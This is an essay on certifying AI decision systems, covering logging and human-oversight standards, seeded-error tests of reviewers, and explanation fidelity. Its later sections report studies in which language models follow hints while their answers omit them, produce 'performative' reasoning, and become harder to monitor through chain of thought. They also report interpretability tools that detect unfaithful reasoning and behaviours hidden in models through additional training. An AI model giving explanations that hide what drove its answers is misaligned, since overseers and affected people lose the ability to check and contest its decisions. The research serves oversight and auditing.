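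Cobbe and colleagues insist that records must show what actually happens, because daily practice tends to depart from written procedure. A manual might require officers to read the claim before the software's proposal, while the screen displays the proposal first. They also warn against recording everything. Too much information can make the important facts hard to find, and a detailed archive about vulnerable people puts their privacy at risk. They say information should be relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to the people who will use it. A video of every officer's screen would capture what the officer saw but would be disproportionate, because storing the version of the screen layout and the data that filled it would serve nearly as well.

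### The draft standards on logging

Two draft standards cover the automatic part of these records. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the international draft, ISO/IEC 24970, provides the technical specification, and the European draft, prEN 18229-1, connects it to the AI Act. In June 2026, the international draft was at its final voting stage and the European draft was at public enquiry.

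The European draft, Part 1 of CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, requires providers to design AI systems that can record events automatically throughout their life. The logs must help people identify risky situations and substantial modifications, and help providers monitor the system after sale and deployers monitor it in use. If a hazard could cause irreversible harm, the provider must ensure that the logs last until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. This rule is sensible for reviewability because a person who loses a home or a job may take a long time to learn that software was involved.

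The draft defines traceability under Article 12 of the Act as the ability of an authority or the provider to use the logs to verify that the system operated in line with the version on the market and within its intended purpose. This check does not establish whether the system's decisions were correct, so a benefits tool could pass it on a day when it wrongly refused a hundred claims.

The draft also has a clause on recording the people involved in a review, but only in its special rules for remote biometric identification. For other systems, a record of the reviewer's actions would most likely fall under the clause on events that help deployers monitor a system's operation.

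ISO/IEC's *AI system logging* (2025), an earlier version of the international draft, is more explicit about people. Its examples of events to log include a user overriding the system, and it lists inputs, outputs, decisions, surrounding conditions and notes that people add by hand as possible log contents. These are optional. The organisation must choose which events to log on the basis of risk, so two careful providers of hiring software could keep quite different logs.

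An auditor could still check the technical documentation, which must explain and justify the criteria for choosing which events to log. It must also specify how the system interacts with the people who control it and what happens when the log runs out of memory. An outsider can check these points using documents and a few trials.

The introduction to the international draft says that developers often can't know what is important to log until a system is running, so the European draft has a clause on continually reassessing which events to log. A certificate on logging should therefore have an expiry date, even if the software never changes, because the first year of use may show that the logs omit a fact needed to resolve complaints.

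Besides reading policies, a certifier could test the records by drawing fifty past decisions at random, giving the files to a competent person who had no part in the decisions, and counting how many that person can reconstruct. This would not measure how well the original reviewers did their work.

### The draft standard on human oversight

Part 3 of the European framework, prEN 18229-3, covers the reviewers. DIN, the German standards body, published the draft on 7 August 2026 for comment until 7 October. Drafts can change considerably after public comment. The table of contents in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows how the draft divides the subject, but not how demanding its requirements are.

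Oversight measures can be sorted into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring, which would fail in different ways. In retrospective review, a person examines decisions the system has already made, with time to think, but the harm may already have happened. In alert-triggered intervention, a person steps in only when the system raises an alert, so they may never see a mistake the system made with high confidence. Continuous monitoring, as in a control room, depends on people staying attentive through long periods when nothing goes wrong. A statement that a system has "human oversight" could refer to any of the three.

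Other clauses cover the time available to react, overseer overload, and cases where real-time intervention is technically impossible. The draft also sets functional requirements for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output.

One clause covers awareness of automation bias and another covers testing for it. Separating them improves on the Act, which requires only that overseers can remain aware of the bias. An officer who can describe the bias accurately may still approve every proposal. The testing clause is less than a page long, so it is unlikely to contain a detailed protocol, but even a short requirement to test would change what an auditor could ask for.

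The contents are most specific about remote biometric identification, where they include technical measures to stop the system from releasing unreviewed identifications, mechanisms to keep the reviewers independent, and requirements for the reviewers' competence. The Act requires two people to confirm a match separately, and their independence affects how many errors they catch. If each reviewer catches 60 per cent of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both miss the same false match in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 per cent of cases, so together they catch 84 per cent. If the second reviewer sees the first one's verdict and always agrees, the pair catches only 60 per cent, at twice the cost. Two reviewers who both look first at the machine's answer will catch somewhere between 60 and 84 per cent.

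ISO/IEC 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), was open for comment until February 2026. ISO/IEC says it covers human control and monitoring of AI systems, for organisations of all types. It extends an earlier specification, ISO/IEC TS 8200, which provides terms for taking, handing over and releasing control of a system. It may help an organisation design its reviews, but it would not be a basis for a certificate because it is only guidance.

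### Ticking boxes and testing people

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe two ways to assess human oversight. In the first, an auditor uses a checklist to check whether the overseers have been told about automation bias and adequately trained, and whether there is a stop button. The second is an empirical test that has the overseers monitor the system for a set period and measures whether they detect and correct its bad outputs.

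The checklist is cheap, and different auditors can apply it consistently. But an organisation can satisfy every item while its reviewers miss most errors. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and that an organisation can always argue afterwards that its arrangement was the best possible. The checklist could also grow indefinitely, since someone could always add items such as the reviewers' qualifications or the length of their shifts.

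Testing whether reviewers find errors requires people trained in psychology or human-computer interaction to design the studies and interpret the results, and a finding from one workplace may not hold in another. Nobody has settled how often to repeat a test, including whether a software update or a change of staff should trigger a new one. People also disagree about what counts as an error in some cases. Researchers can plant a wrong date of birth without controversy, but to plant an "unfair" decision they must choose between conflicting definitions of fairness.

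Langer and colleagues suggest using a checklist, and adding an empirical test where the checklist gives no clear result. That seems too lenient for a certificate that makes a claim about reviewers. A checklist covers only the arrangements for review, so the auditor would skip the test where the paperwork looks best, without having checked whether the reviewers find errors. It is better to use the checklist to screen out organisations that cannot pass, such as those whose reviewers lack the authority to override anything, and to test the rest.

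Many organisations rely on a personal declaration from the reviewer. The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026), part of its policy on the use of AI, asks reviewers to check, before releasing AI-assisted work, that they can honestly say they are responsible for it and that "if this is wrong, it's on me". Under the policy, higher-risk uses should have more detailed safeguards, while checking a sample may be enough for repetitive tasks such as reading text from scanned pages. A declaration like this may well make reviewers more careful, but it provides no evidence of how many errors they find.

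### What experiments have found

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, count oversight as effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe. At the least demanding level, a person takes over when the system fails. At the next, the person detects errors in its outputs and decides whether to override them. The most demanding level is synergy, where people correct the bad outputs and leave the good ones alone, so that the person and the system together do better than either would alone. The research the paper cites, some of it from 2025, finds that overseers can miss inaccurate outputs, intervene ineffectively, and add errors and biases of their own.

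Reviewers can become much less accurate when an AI system's suggestion is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the other 40 were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20 per cent of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced were misled less often, but their accuracy still fell from 82 per cent to about 46 per cent.

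The result also shows why overall accuracy is a poor basis for a certificate. If the supposed AI had been wrong in one case out of twenty, and the inexperienced radiologists had behaved in the same way, they would have been right in about 77 per cent of all cases, despite being right in only 20 per cent of those where the AI was wrong and a reviewer was needed. The more accurate the system, the fewer such cases there are and the less they affect the average.

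*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Combining the two tended to improve results where people outperformed the AI and worsen them where the AI outperformed people. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and AI systems have improved greatly since. If the pattern still holds, an ordinary reviewer now lowers accuracy on more tasks, by overturning correct outputs more often than wrong ones.

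Review can still be useful in such tasks, because a reviewer may catch a rare catastrophic error or hear about a circumstance that the applicant didn't put on the form. Average accuracy gives little weight to either. But a seller who advertises human review as a guarantee of quality needs evidence for that task.

### Green's critique and the replies

The legal scholar and data scientist Ben Green drew a stronger conclusion in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green examined 41 policies and found that they rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms. The evidence suggested that people mostly can't do what the policies ask of them. Green argues that requiring human oversight therefore does harm by giving false reassurance. Agencies adopt faulty or controversial tools that they might otherwise have rejected, and when something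 goes wrong, the vendor and the agency can blame the person who was supposed to be in control.

Green proposed moving the burden to institutions by requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show with evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public could then review that justification before the agency was allowed to go ahead.

Much of the later literature accepts the diagnosis but disputes the pessimism. Gaube and colleagues agree that oversight is sometimes beyond human ability, and that poor design can create an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. They see this as a design problem, and argue that organisations should assign oversight explicitly, train people for it and give them real authority. Organisations should also add layers of oversight, so that someone watches for patterns across many decisions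 while others check single outputs. A radiologist who corrects one report will not notice that the system has been slowly getting worse for a month, but a colleague who follows the aggregate figures might.

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, takes a similar view. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists a dozen flawed assumptions, including that automation does not influence human judgement and that operators have the authority to decide. It then proposes remedies, including sufficient time for each review, training, and regular audits. Another is "institutionalised distrust", an approach associated with the legal scholar Johann Laux, which treats overseers as fallible and builds in checks on them too.

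Green would allow human oversight that has evidence behind it, and Langer and colleagues want to produce such evidence, so their positions are closer than they first appear. They differ on what an organisation should do in the meantime, when it has a reviewer but no test of whether the reviewer finds errors. Green thinks the organisation should give that reviewer no weight when deciding whether to adopt the system. This is also the right default for a certifier, because a certificate that credited an untested reviewer would give the false reassurance that Green describes.

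Green's worry about legitimacy is harder to answer with a test. Even if reviewers caught nine in ten errors made by a tool that predicts which families will neglect their children, people could still reasonably object to the tool. A good detection rate can also hide a bad system. The EDPS states in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* that a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm is not fit for use until it is fixed.

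The EDPS cites Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame for a failure and so protects the system, as the front of a car absorbs a collision to protect the driver. A reviewer who signs for the output in a declaration like Oregon's, but has two minutes per case and cannot see the inputs, is in that position.

### A seeded-error test

The most direct way to find out whether reviewers catch errors is a seeded-error test, in which the assessor places known errors among real cases and counts how many the reviewers find. The mammography experiment had this form, and public bodies now recommend versions of it. AESIA describes a "forced error" mode, which the provider builds into the system and the deployer switches on to test its staff. In one of its examples, the software proposes an amount of aid that doesn't match a family's income and needs, and the official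 has to notice the error, mark it and enter the right amount. The EDPS checklist includes regularly injecting anomalies and recording how accurately and quickly operators respond, and it lists the error detection rate as a possible performance indicator. The EDPS says the checklist is for self-assessment and is not a formal compliance tool.

AESIA would allow planted errors only in a test environment, because in live work they could lead to wrong decisions on real cases. This protects claimants, but reviewers who know they are being tested may concentrate harder than they do in routine work. The EDPS would permit planted errors wherever they don't affect individuals or harm the operators' performance. An office could protect claimants and still test reviewers under normal conditions by mixing copies of old cases into the normal queue and blocking any decision on them from taking effect.

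The assessor also has to choose which errors to plant. Obvious errors inflate the score, and so does planting too many, because reviewers have more reason to look when one case in five contains an error than when one in two hundred does. The fairest sample consists of mistakes the system has made, in roughly the proportions in which it makes them, with the most harmful kinds counted separately.

#### Twenty errors and two hundred

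Suppose that the benefits office plants 20 errors and its officers find 11. The detection rate is 55 per cent, but with only 20 errors, luck plays a large part. A common way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval. For a share *p* of *n* planted errors, its limits are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. With *p* = 0.55 and *n* = 20, the interval runs from about 34 to 74 per cent. If the officers find 110 of 200 errors, the rate is still 55 per cent, but the interval narrows to about 48 to 62 per cent.

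| Result | 95% interval | What a certificate could state | What it could not state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 of 20 found | 34% to 74% | The officers probably find at least a third of errors of this kind | That they find at least half |
| 110 of 200 found | 48% to 62% | The officers find roughly half of errors of this kind, and probably at least 45% | That they find more than half |

Even a sample of 200 errors is not quite large enough to show that the officers find most errors. At the same detection rate, it would take about 400 to raise the lower limit above 50 per cent.

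A small test is more useful for rejecting a claim than for supporting one. If the pass mark were 80 per cent, finding 11 of 20 errors would be enough to refuse the certificate, because the whole confidence interval lies below the mark. The officers would pass only if they found all 20, because the interval's lower limit would then be 84 per cent but would fall to 76 per cent if they missed one.

These intervals assume that the results are independent, which is rarely true. If ten officers see 20 errors each, a careless officer will miss many of them, so the 200 results contain less information than 200 independent ones would. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of errors per officer and *ρ* measures how alike one officer's results are. With *m* = 20 and a modest *ρ* of 0.1, the divisor is 2.9, so the 200 results are worth about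 69 independent ones and the interval widens to about 43 to 66 per cent. Testing more officers on fewer errors each would make a better test.

#### Correct outputs and the unaided baseline

An officer who rejects every proposal will find all the planted errors, so the test also has to include correct proposals and count how many the officers wrongly overturn. Suppose the software handles 10,000 claims and gets 5 per cent of them wrong. The officers correct 55 per cent of the 500 wrong proposals, which removes 275 errors. If they also overturn 3 per cent of the 9,500 correct ones, they add 285 errors, and the office ends up with 510 errors instead of 500. A certificate that reported only the 55 per cent would therefore be misleading, even though the figure is accurate.

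The office could also give some of the same cases to officers who don't see the software's proposal. The EDPS recommends periodic tests of this kind. If unaided officers decide 80 per cent of the cases correctly, and officers shown a wrong proposal decide 55 per cent correctly, the 25-point difference is an estimate of automation bias. If both groups score 55 per cent, the cases are hard, and warning officers about automation bias will not help.

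#### Whose certificate it would be

The provider builds the logging, so a product certificate could cover a version's ability to record inputs, outputs and overrides. The share of errors that reviewers find depends on the deployer's officers, their training and the number of cases they have to clear in a day. Reviewers using the same software could find 80 per cent of errors in one office and 30 per cent in another. If a provider advertises "human-reviewed decisions" based on a test in one customer's office, the claim may not hold for other customers, whose reviewers the provider doesn't employ.

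A certificate for the benefits office might therefore state that in March its officers, at a normal workload of 40 claims a day, found 110 of 200 planted errors in income and household data and wrongly overturned 3 per cent of correct proposals. It would give a 95 per cent interval of 43 to 66 per cent for the share of errors found, allowing for differences between officers. It would also name the software version and lapse when the version changed, because an update can make the reviewers' earlier training obsolete, as the EDPS points out. It should also lapse if the office raised the workload to 80 claims a day, even if the software and staff stayed the same.

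## Explainability and the difference between a reason and a justification

Even when the records are complete and the inputs are correct, a reviewer may doubt a decision and want to know why the system made it. Many AI products now supply an explanation with each decision. The explanation can be clear, relevant and true in every detail, and still have nothing to do with how the system reached the decision.

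### Rationale and justification

The main international document on explainability is TS 6254, a technical specification that ISO/IEC (2025) published in September 2025. It defines explainability in terms of the reasons for a system's behaviour, which can be either a rationale or a justification. A rationale is the information on which the system in fact based its decision. A justification is information sufficient to choose the decision, and a note to the definition adds that it involves no assumption about what affected the system. An explanation expresses either one in a way that people can understand. The published edition keeps these definitions from the draft.

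Suppose a bank's software first checks an applicant's postcode against a list of areas where past borrowers often defaulted. If the postcode is on the list, the software refuses the loan and stops. Otherwise it checks the applicant's income and refuses anyone who earns less than €30,000 a year. An applicant from a listed area earns €26,000. The software refuses her because of her postcode and never checks her income, but the bank tells her in a letter that her income is below the €30,000 minimum.

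Everything in the letter is true, and her income would have been enough for a refusal, so the letter contains a justification. Under TS 6254 it counts as an explanation. But if she finds a better job and applies again with an income of €32,000, the bank will refuse her again. If the bank had recorded her income wrongly, correcting the mistake would not change the decision. And an investigator checking the bank's letters for discrimination by area, which can be a proxy for ethnic origin, will find that they mention only income.

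TS 6254 gives three examples of what explainability can help people do: find out what caused a wrong decision, check that the system decided on the right grounds, and gain confidence in the system. The letter doesn't help with the first two, which require a rationale, but it may well increase the applicant's confidence. A seller can therefore truthfully call a product explainable under the ISO/IEC definition even though most buyers would disagree, because they take "the reason" to mean what actually led to the decision.

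### Why TS 6254 cannot support a certificate

A certifier could not settle the disagreement by assessing the product against TS 6254. ISO/IEC 12792, a classification of information about AI systems, notes that technical specifications can contain requirements (ISO/IEC, 2025). But the stated scope of TS 6254 is to describe approaches and methods and give guidance on when each one applies. Like ISO 26000, it therefore contains no requirements for a company to meet.

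iTeh's catalogue page for TS 6254 nevertheless has a "Get Certified" panel beside the document, with sponsored listings for certification bodies. The same panel appears beside ISO/IEC 12792, so it is probably a standard feature of the shop, but a buyer could easily conclude that a certificate of explainability exists.

The specification is more useful as a source of terms. It distinguishes evaluating a system's explanations from using explanations to evaluate the system, and it defines two properties that a laboratory could measure. Behavioural accuracy is how closely the outcomes an explanation leads to match the system's actual decisions. Simulatability is how well people can work out the system's output in their heads from the information they receive. Neither definition includes a pass mark, but the owner of a certification scheme could add one, for instance by requiring that at least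 98 per cent of refusal letters cite a factor the software used. An auditor could check this against the software's logs.

ISO/IEC's draft annex on how people misread explanations lists confirmation bias, over-interpretation, misinterpretation and a tendency to "abhor a vacuum", and has a separate part on explanations that are too persuasive. In the loan example, a bank clerk who already thought the applicant couldn't afford the loan would find the letter convincing without checking anything. The applicant might over-interpret it and conclude that another €4,000 a year would have got her the loan. The annex is informative, which in ISO's terminology means it adds no requirements, but it suggests that a certifier should avoid relying on surveys that ask readers whether they found an explanation helpful. Such surveys will favour persuasive explanations, and a false explanation can be as persuasive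 as a true one.

### Standards on transparency

Some transparency standards come closer to setting requirements. But transparency concerns the information available about a system, and TS 6254 explicitly excludes it from explainability. The bank could publish thorough documentation of its software and still send the applicant the same letter.

ISO/IEC 12792, published in November 2025 and adopted unchanged as a European standard, sorts this information into four levels: the system's context, the system, its models and its datasets. Not every item applies to every system, and an organisation may weigh the benefits and drawbacks of disclosing each one. ISO/IEC intend the classification partly as a basis for more specific standards. An assessor could use it to organise questions, but it doesn't set criteria for adequate answers.

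IEEE 7001-2021, a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems from the engineering association IEEE, goes further by setting out levels of transparency that an assessor can test. It has separate scales for groups such as users and accident investigators, so a certificate could state which level a system reaches for each group. One of the levels for users requires a function that explains, on request, what the system has just done. An assessor can easily confirm that this function exists, but would also need to test whether its answers are true, because the bank's software could respond with the sentence about income.

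The European draft prEN 18229-2 is the transparency part of CEN's AI trustworthiness framework. According to its abstract, it contains requirements as well as terminology, concepts and guidance, mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. If the final standard keeps the requirements, it will give assessors something to check, which TS 6254 does not. It would still matter whether the requirements concern the information a provider supplies with the system or the truth of the explanations the system later produces.

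Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026), in *In Terms of Explainability*, would change the definition of an explanation. They compare four earlier definitions, all of which depend on whether an explanation helps its audience understand something. They combine these into one, which defines an explanation as information that contributes to a typical recipient's understanding of a matter, in a given context and for a given goal. They then propose adding the goodness of the explanation, and with it correctness. They see uniform definitions as a step towards certifying and auditing explainable systems. The bank's letter would fail the definition with correctness added if "correct" meant correct about the cause of the decision, but would pass if it meant only that each sentence has to be true.

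### Four kinds of explanation

Some software needs no separate explanation because people can read its rules. TS 6254 calls this intrinsic interpretability. For example, anyone who has the two rules and the postcode list in the bank's program can work out why it refused a loan. Access alone isn't enough, however, because a structure of millions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) is not usually intelligible, as a note in TS 6254 points out. For such models, developers rely on other kinds of explanation.

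#### Feature attribution

A feature attribution assigns each input a share of the credit for a decision. Developers usually compute it after training, without changing the model. One family of methods uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. These methods start with the file of a reference applicant, here someone with a high income in an unlisted area. They replace that person's details with the applicant's one at a time and record how much each replacement changes the result. They then average each detail's effect over every possible order of replacement.

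Write *v* = 1 for a refusal and *v* = 0 for an approval. In the loan example, *v* is 0 with neither of the applicant's details, 1 with her postcode alone, 1 with her income alone, and 1 with both. If the method adds her income first, the result changes from 0 to 1. If it adds her income second, the result stays at 1. The Shapley value of her income is therefore

½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = ½,

and by the same calculation her postcode also gets ½. The method gives her income half of the credit although the software never read it.

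The calculation is correct, but it uses only inputs and outputs. A second bank whose program checked income first and postcode second would refuse the same applicants, so it would get the same attributions. No test restricted to inputs and outputs can tell the two programs apart. The tester needs a log of which rule applied, or some other view of how the program works internally. Whether an auditor can obtain this is a separate problem.

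In *TRACE*, a proposed framework for monitoring explanations, Pathak (2026) recounts two weaknesses of common explanation tools. Researchers have built biased models for which SHAP, a tool that computes Shapley values, produces explanations that hide the bias. LIME, which fits a simple model to the behaviour of a complex one around a single case, relies on random samples, so it can explain the same prediction differently from one run to the next.

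#### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation identifies a small change to the inputs that would have altered the decision. The refused applicant would have got the loan only with both a higher income and a different address, so a correct counterfactual would have revealed the role of the postcode. The bank's letter implies a false counterfactual if she took it to mean that €30,000 would have been enough. A tester could show that it is false by running the program again with the higher income.

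Counterfactuals are easy to test from outside. But they fall short of a rationale because, as Pathak notes, they deliberately leave out the model's internal logic. The same decision may also have many possible counterfactuals. A bank might tell one applicant to earn more and another to borrow less, and someone has to choose which advice people receive.

#### A language model's stated reasoning

A language model can write out reasons in ordinary sentences, either before it answers (a chain of thought) or afterwards, when a user asks. Such explanations are the easiest kind to read and probably the most convincing to a non-specialist. But the model generates them in the same way as any other text, so they can't be assumed to describe its reasoning just because they seem to. Researchers have had to test by experiment whether they do.

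### Fidelity, stability and comprehension

Fidelity measures how often an explanation, applied as a rule, predicts what the system does. It corresponds roughly to behavioural accuracy in TS 6254. Suppose a lender explains its decisions with a simple rule about income and debt, and a laboratory applies the rule to 1,000 past decisions.

| Actual decision | Rule predicts approval | Rule predicts refusal | Fidelity |
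|---|---|---|---|
| 900 approvals | 890 | 10 | 98.9% |
| 100 refusals | 40 | 60 | 60% |
| All 1,000 | 930 | 70 | 95% |

The lender could truthfully advertise a fidelity of 95 per cent, but fidelity is only 60 per cent for the applicants it refused, with a 95 per cent Wilson interval of about 50 to 69 per cent. The overall figure is high mainly because most applicants get a loan. A rule that predicted approval for everyone would score 90 per cent and explain none of the refusals. The lender's rule cannot explain the outcome for the 40 refused applicants it would have approved, and they most need an explanation. A certificate should therefore report fidelity separately for each outcome.

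A justification can have high fidelity without being the rationale. If everyone in the first bank's listed areas happened to earn less than €30,000, a rule about income alone would predict all its refusals, including those based on postcode. To expose the difference, the laboratory would have to make up applications that don't occur in the bank's records, such as one from a high earner in a listed area.

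Stability measures whether the explanation stays the same when it should. A tester can explain the same decision twice, explain two nearly identical applications, or compare two methods on one case. A common measure for comparing methods is Kendall's τ, which counts how many pairs of factors appear in the same order in both rankings and how many don't. Suppose one method ranks the factors as income, debt, account age and postcode, and another ranks them as income, postcode, debt and account age. Four of the six pairs are in the same order and two are not, so τ = (4 − 2)/6 ≈ 0.33, on a scale from −1 to 1. An applicant who received the first ranking would have little reason to ask about the postcode, although the other method ranks it second.

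Pathak scores each explanation by combining confidence in the explanation (weighted 0.5), agreement between SHAP and LIME (0.3) and stability over time (0.2). Pathak applied the score to a fraud detection system that processed 50,000 transactions a day with an accuracy of 98.46 per cent. On the day of an audit, 23 per cent of its decisions had no explanation above the required score. Among transactions above $10,000, the riskiest category, the share was 62 per cent. The exact figures deserve little weight because they come from one independent author's account of an unnamed system, but they are a realistic example of how a good average can hide poor explanations where they matter most. A false explanation can also score well, because two methods can agree and both be wrong, and a false explanation can be stable over time, as it would be if the bank sent every refused low earner the letter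 about income.

The third measure is human comprehension. A researcher can show people explanations of some decisions and then ask them to predict the system's decisions in new cases, while a second group makes the same predictions without explanations. The test cases should include as many refusals as approvals, because the lender approves nine in ten applications and a participant who always answered "approved" would otherwise be right 90% of the time.

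The researcher should also score separately whether participants apply the explanation as written and whether their predictions match the system. Participants who understood the lender's rule perfectly would correctly predict only 60 per cent of its refusals, and better training would not help. If the rule had a fidelity of 99 per cent and participants still scored 60 per cent, the explanation would be accurate but too hard to follow. Even good scores on both measures would not show that reviewers who read the explanations catch more of the system's errors. Showing that requires a seeded-error test.

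### Whether stated reasoning reflects what drove the answer

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (2026) reports that Barez and colleagues divide faithfulness into procedural soundness, causal relevance and completeness, and find that current methods often fail all three. The bank's letter helps show why these three properties need separate tests. Its one step of reasoning is sound, since €26,000 is less than €30,000. But that step is not causally relevant, because the software didn't use the income, and the letter is incomplete, because it omits the postcode.

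In a common experiment, researchers give a model a question and add a hint that points to a particular answer, such as a remark that an expert favours option B. If the model switches to B when given the hint, the hint influenced the answer. The researchers then check whether the model's explanation mentions the hint. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) recounts that Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025) both found that models frequently followed a hint without mentioning it.

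*Lie to Me* (2026) compares the "thinking" text that a reasoning model generates first with the answer it then gives the user, which earlier work had not done in this way. In three models, the gap between the two was nearly total.

| Model | Thinking text acknowledges the hint | Answer acknowledges the hint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

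These percentages come from a keyword search, so they show the size of the gap only roughly. A keyword can also appear in a sentence that misdescribes the hint's role. The result still matters a great deal for certifying explanations, because a customer often sees only the answer. A bank's record of the thinking text might mention the postcode even though the answer it sends the applicant doesn't.

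The high percentages for thinking text are not good evidence that models have become more faithful. *Lie to Me* cites an earlier figure of 39 per cent for DeepSeek R1, an older model from the company that made the third model in the table, but warns that the two studies used different questions, hints and classification methods.

In other experiments, researchers alter a model's written reasoning and check whether its answer changes. If it doesn't, the answer probably didn't depend on the altered step. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* lists work by Lanham and colleagues in 2023 and Paul and colleagues in 2024 that found signs of unfaithfulness with such methods, especially in larger models. In 2026 Boppana and colleagues found that a model's reasoning can be "performative", meaning that the model keeps generating it long after settling on an answer. Most of these studies test whole responses,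 but a person who wants to challenge a decision would usually prefer to know whether a particular step made a difference.

Training offers a partial explanation. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's developers rewarded it for correct answers and proper formatting, regardless of the content of its reasoning. Kimi K1.5's developers also judged reasoning largely by whether it led to the right answer. Such training favours text that helps the model reach correct answers, but it rewards a valid derivation no more than an invalid one that reaches the same answer.

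Written reasoning does, however, tend to be faithful when the model needs it to perform the task, according to 2025 observations by Emmons and colleagues and by Sydney Von Arx, cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*. A model that cannot do a long calculation without writing down the intermediate results has to use what it writes. But a model can refuse a loan on the basis of a postcode without writing anything down, so stated reasoning is likely to be least reliable for quick judgements about people, which are among the decisions buyers most want explained.

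A laboratory could turn the hint experiment into a certification test. It could run 200 pairs of loan applications that differ only in the postcode. If the decision changed in 50 pairs, and the explanation of the refusal mentioned the postcode in 10 of those, the disclosure rate for postcode would be 20 per cent. This figure would apply only to one factor in one version of one product, and even a rate of 100 per cent would not prove that the explanations were complete. But a buyer can understand the measure, and a second laboratory could repeat the test.

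### What researchers can read inside a model

If a model's stated reasoning is unreliable, the alternative is to examine its internal activity while it produces an answer. This field is called interpretability, and for years its most ambitious goal was a full account of how a model works. Anthropic's team pursued that goal by decomposing networks into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) reports that the team has moved away from this goal and now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar move away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" by Google DeepMind's team a year earlier.

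One of Lindsey's reasons bears directly on stated reasoning. Anthropic found that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If faithful reasoning depends on the model's need to write things down, it should become less common as models need to write less. A certificate based on last year's model could be wrong about this year's model even if nobody tried to make the explanations worse.

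Lindsey argues that as written reasoning becomes harder to monitor, improving, testing and deploying tools that inspect a model's internal activity directly becomes more urgent. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improve one of these tools, the Jacobian lens. It reads out the concepts that a model represents in its intermediate layers, before any words appear, by calculating how small changes in the internal activity would affect the output. The original lens averages this calculation over many positions in text, some of them very noisy. The new version groups similar activity and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. They describe the work as preliminary, but in their tests the new version recovered the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original.

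Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, use a related technique to test faithfulness. Their system, VERITAS, describes how the model's internal reasoning develops at each word or part of a word the model writes, and a classifier uses features of these descriptions to detect unfaithful reasoning. They report that the method also works on other datasets and types of model.

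Shone and Dunlap (2026) argue in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that individual neurons, the smallest units of a network, are easier to interpret than earlier work assumed. In their experiments on models with public weights, selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that someone had hidden in a model through additional training.

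For a certifier, these tools are better suited to challenging an explanation than to confirming one. If a lens showed that a model was representing the applicant's neighbourhood while its written reasoning mentioned only her income, the assessor would have good grounds to investigate further. If the lens showed nothing about the neighbourhood, the assessor still could not rule out that it had played a part, because the lens might have missed it. No laboratory can yet certify that it has the complete rationale for a large language model's decision.

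### When a justification is enough

Some would reply that people don't need the rationale to contest a decision. The best support for this view in the standards is a passage on end users in ISO/IEC TS 6254. It notes that several paths often lead from the input to the output, and that an explanation can favour comprehension and control over faithfulness to the system's inner workings by picking out the aspects the user controls. On this view, telling the applicant about her income helps because she may be able to change it, whereas describing the calculations inside a neural network would give her nothing she could use to contest the decision.

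A loan officer may refuse an applicant because she dislikes his manner, without realizing it, and sincerely explain that his income is below the bank's minimum. An appeals panel can still check whether the income figure is right, whether the minimum is lawful and whether the bank applies it to everyone. If the explanation passes these checks, the refusal was defensible whatever her motive. It would be odd to demand more self-knowledge from software than from the officer.

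This is a good argument for some purposes, but it relies on a condition that the bank in the example doesn't meet. The applicant can use the stated ground only if it binds the bank, meaning that the bank must approve the loan once her income reaches €30,000 and nothing else changes. If the bank can then refuse her because of her postcode, she has contested a ground that made no difference. For an applicant who wants to change the outcome, a justification is therefore adequate when the bank either gives every ground that would be sufficient for a refusal or commits itself to the ones it gives.

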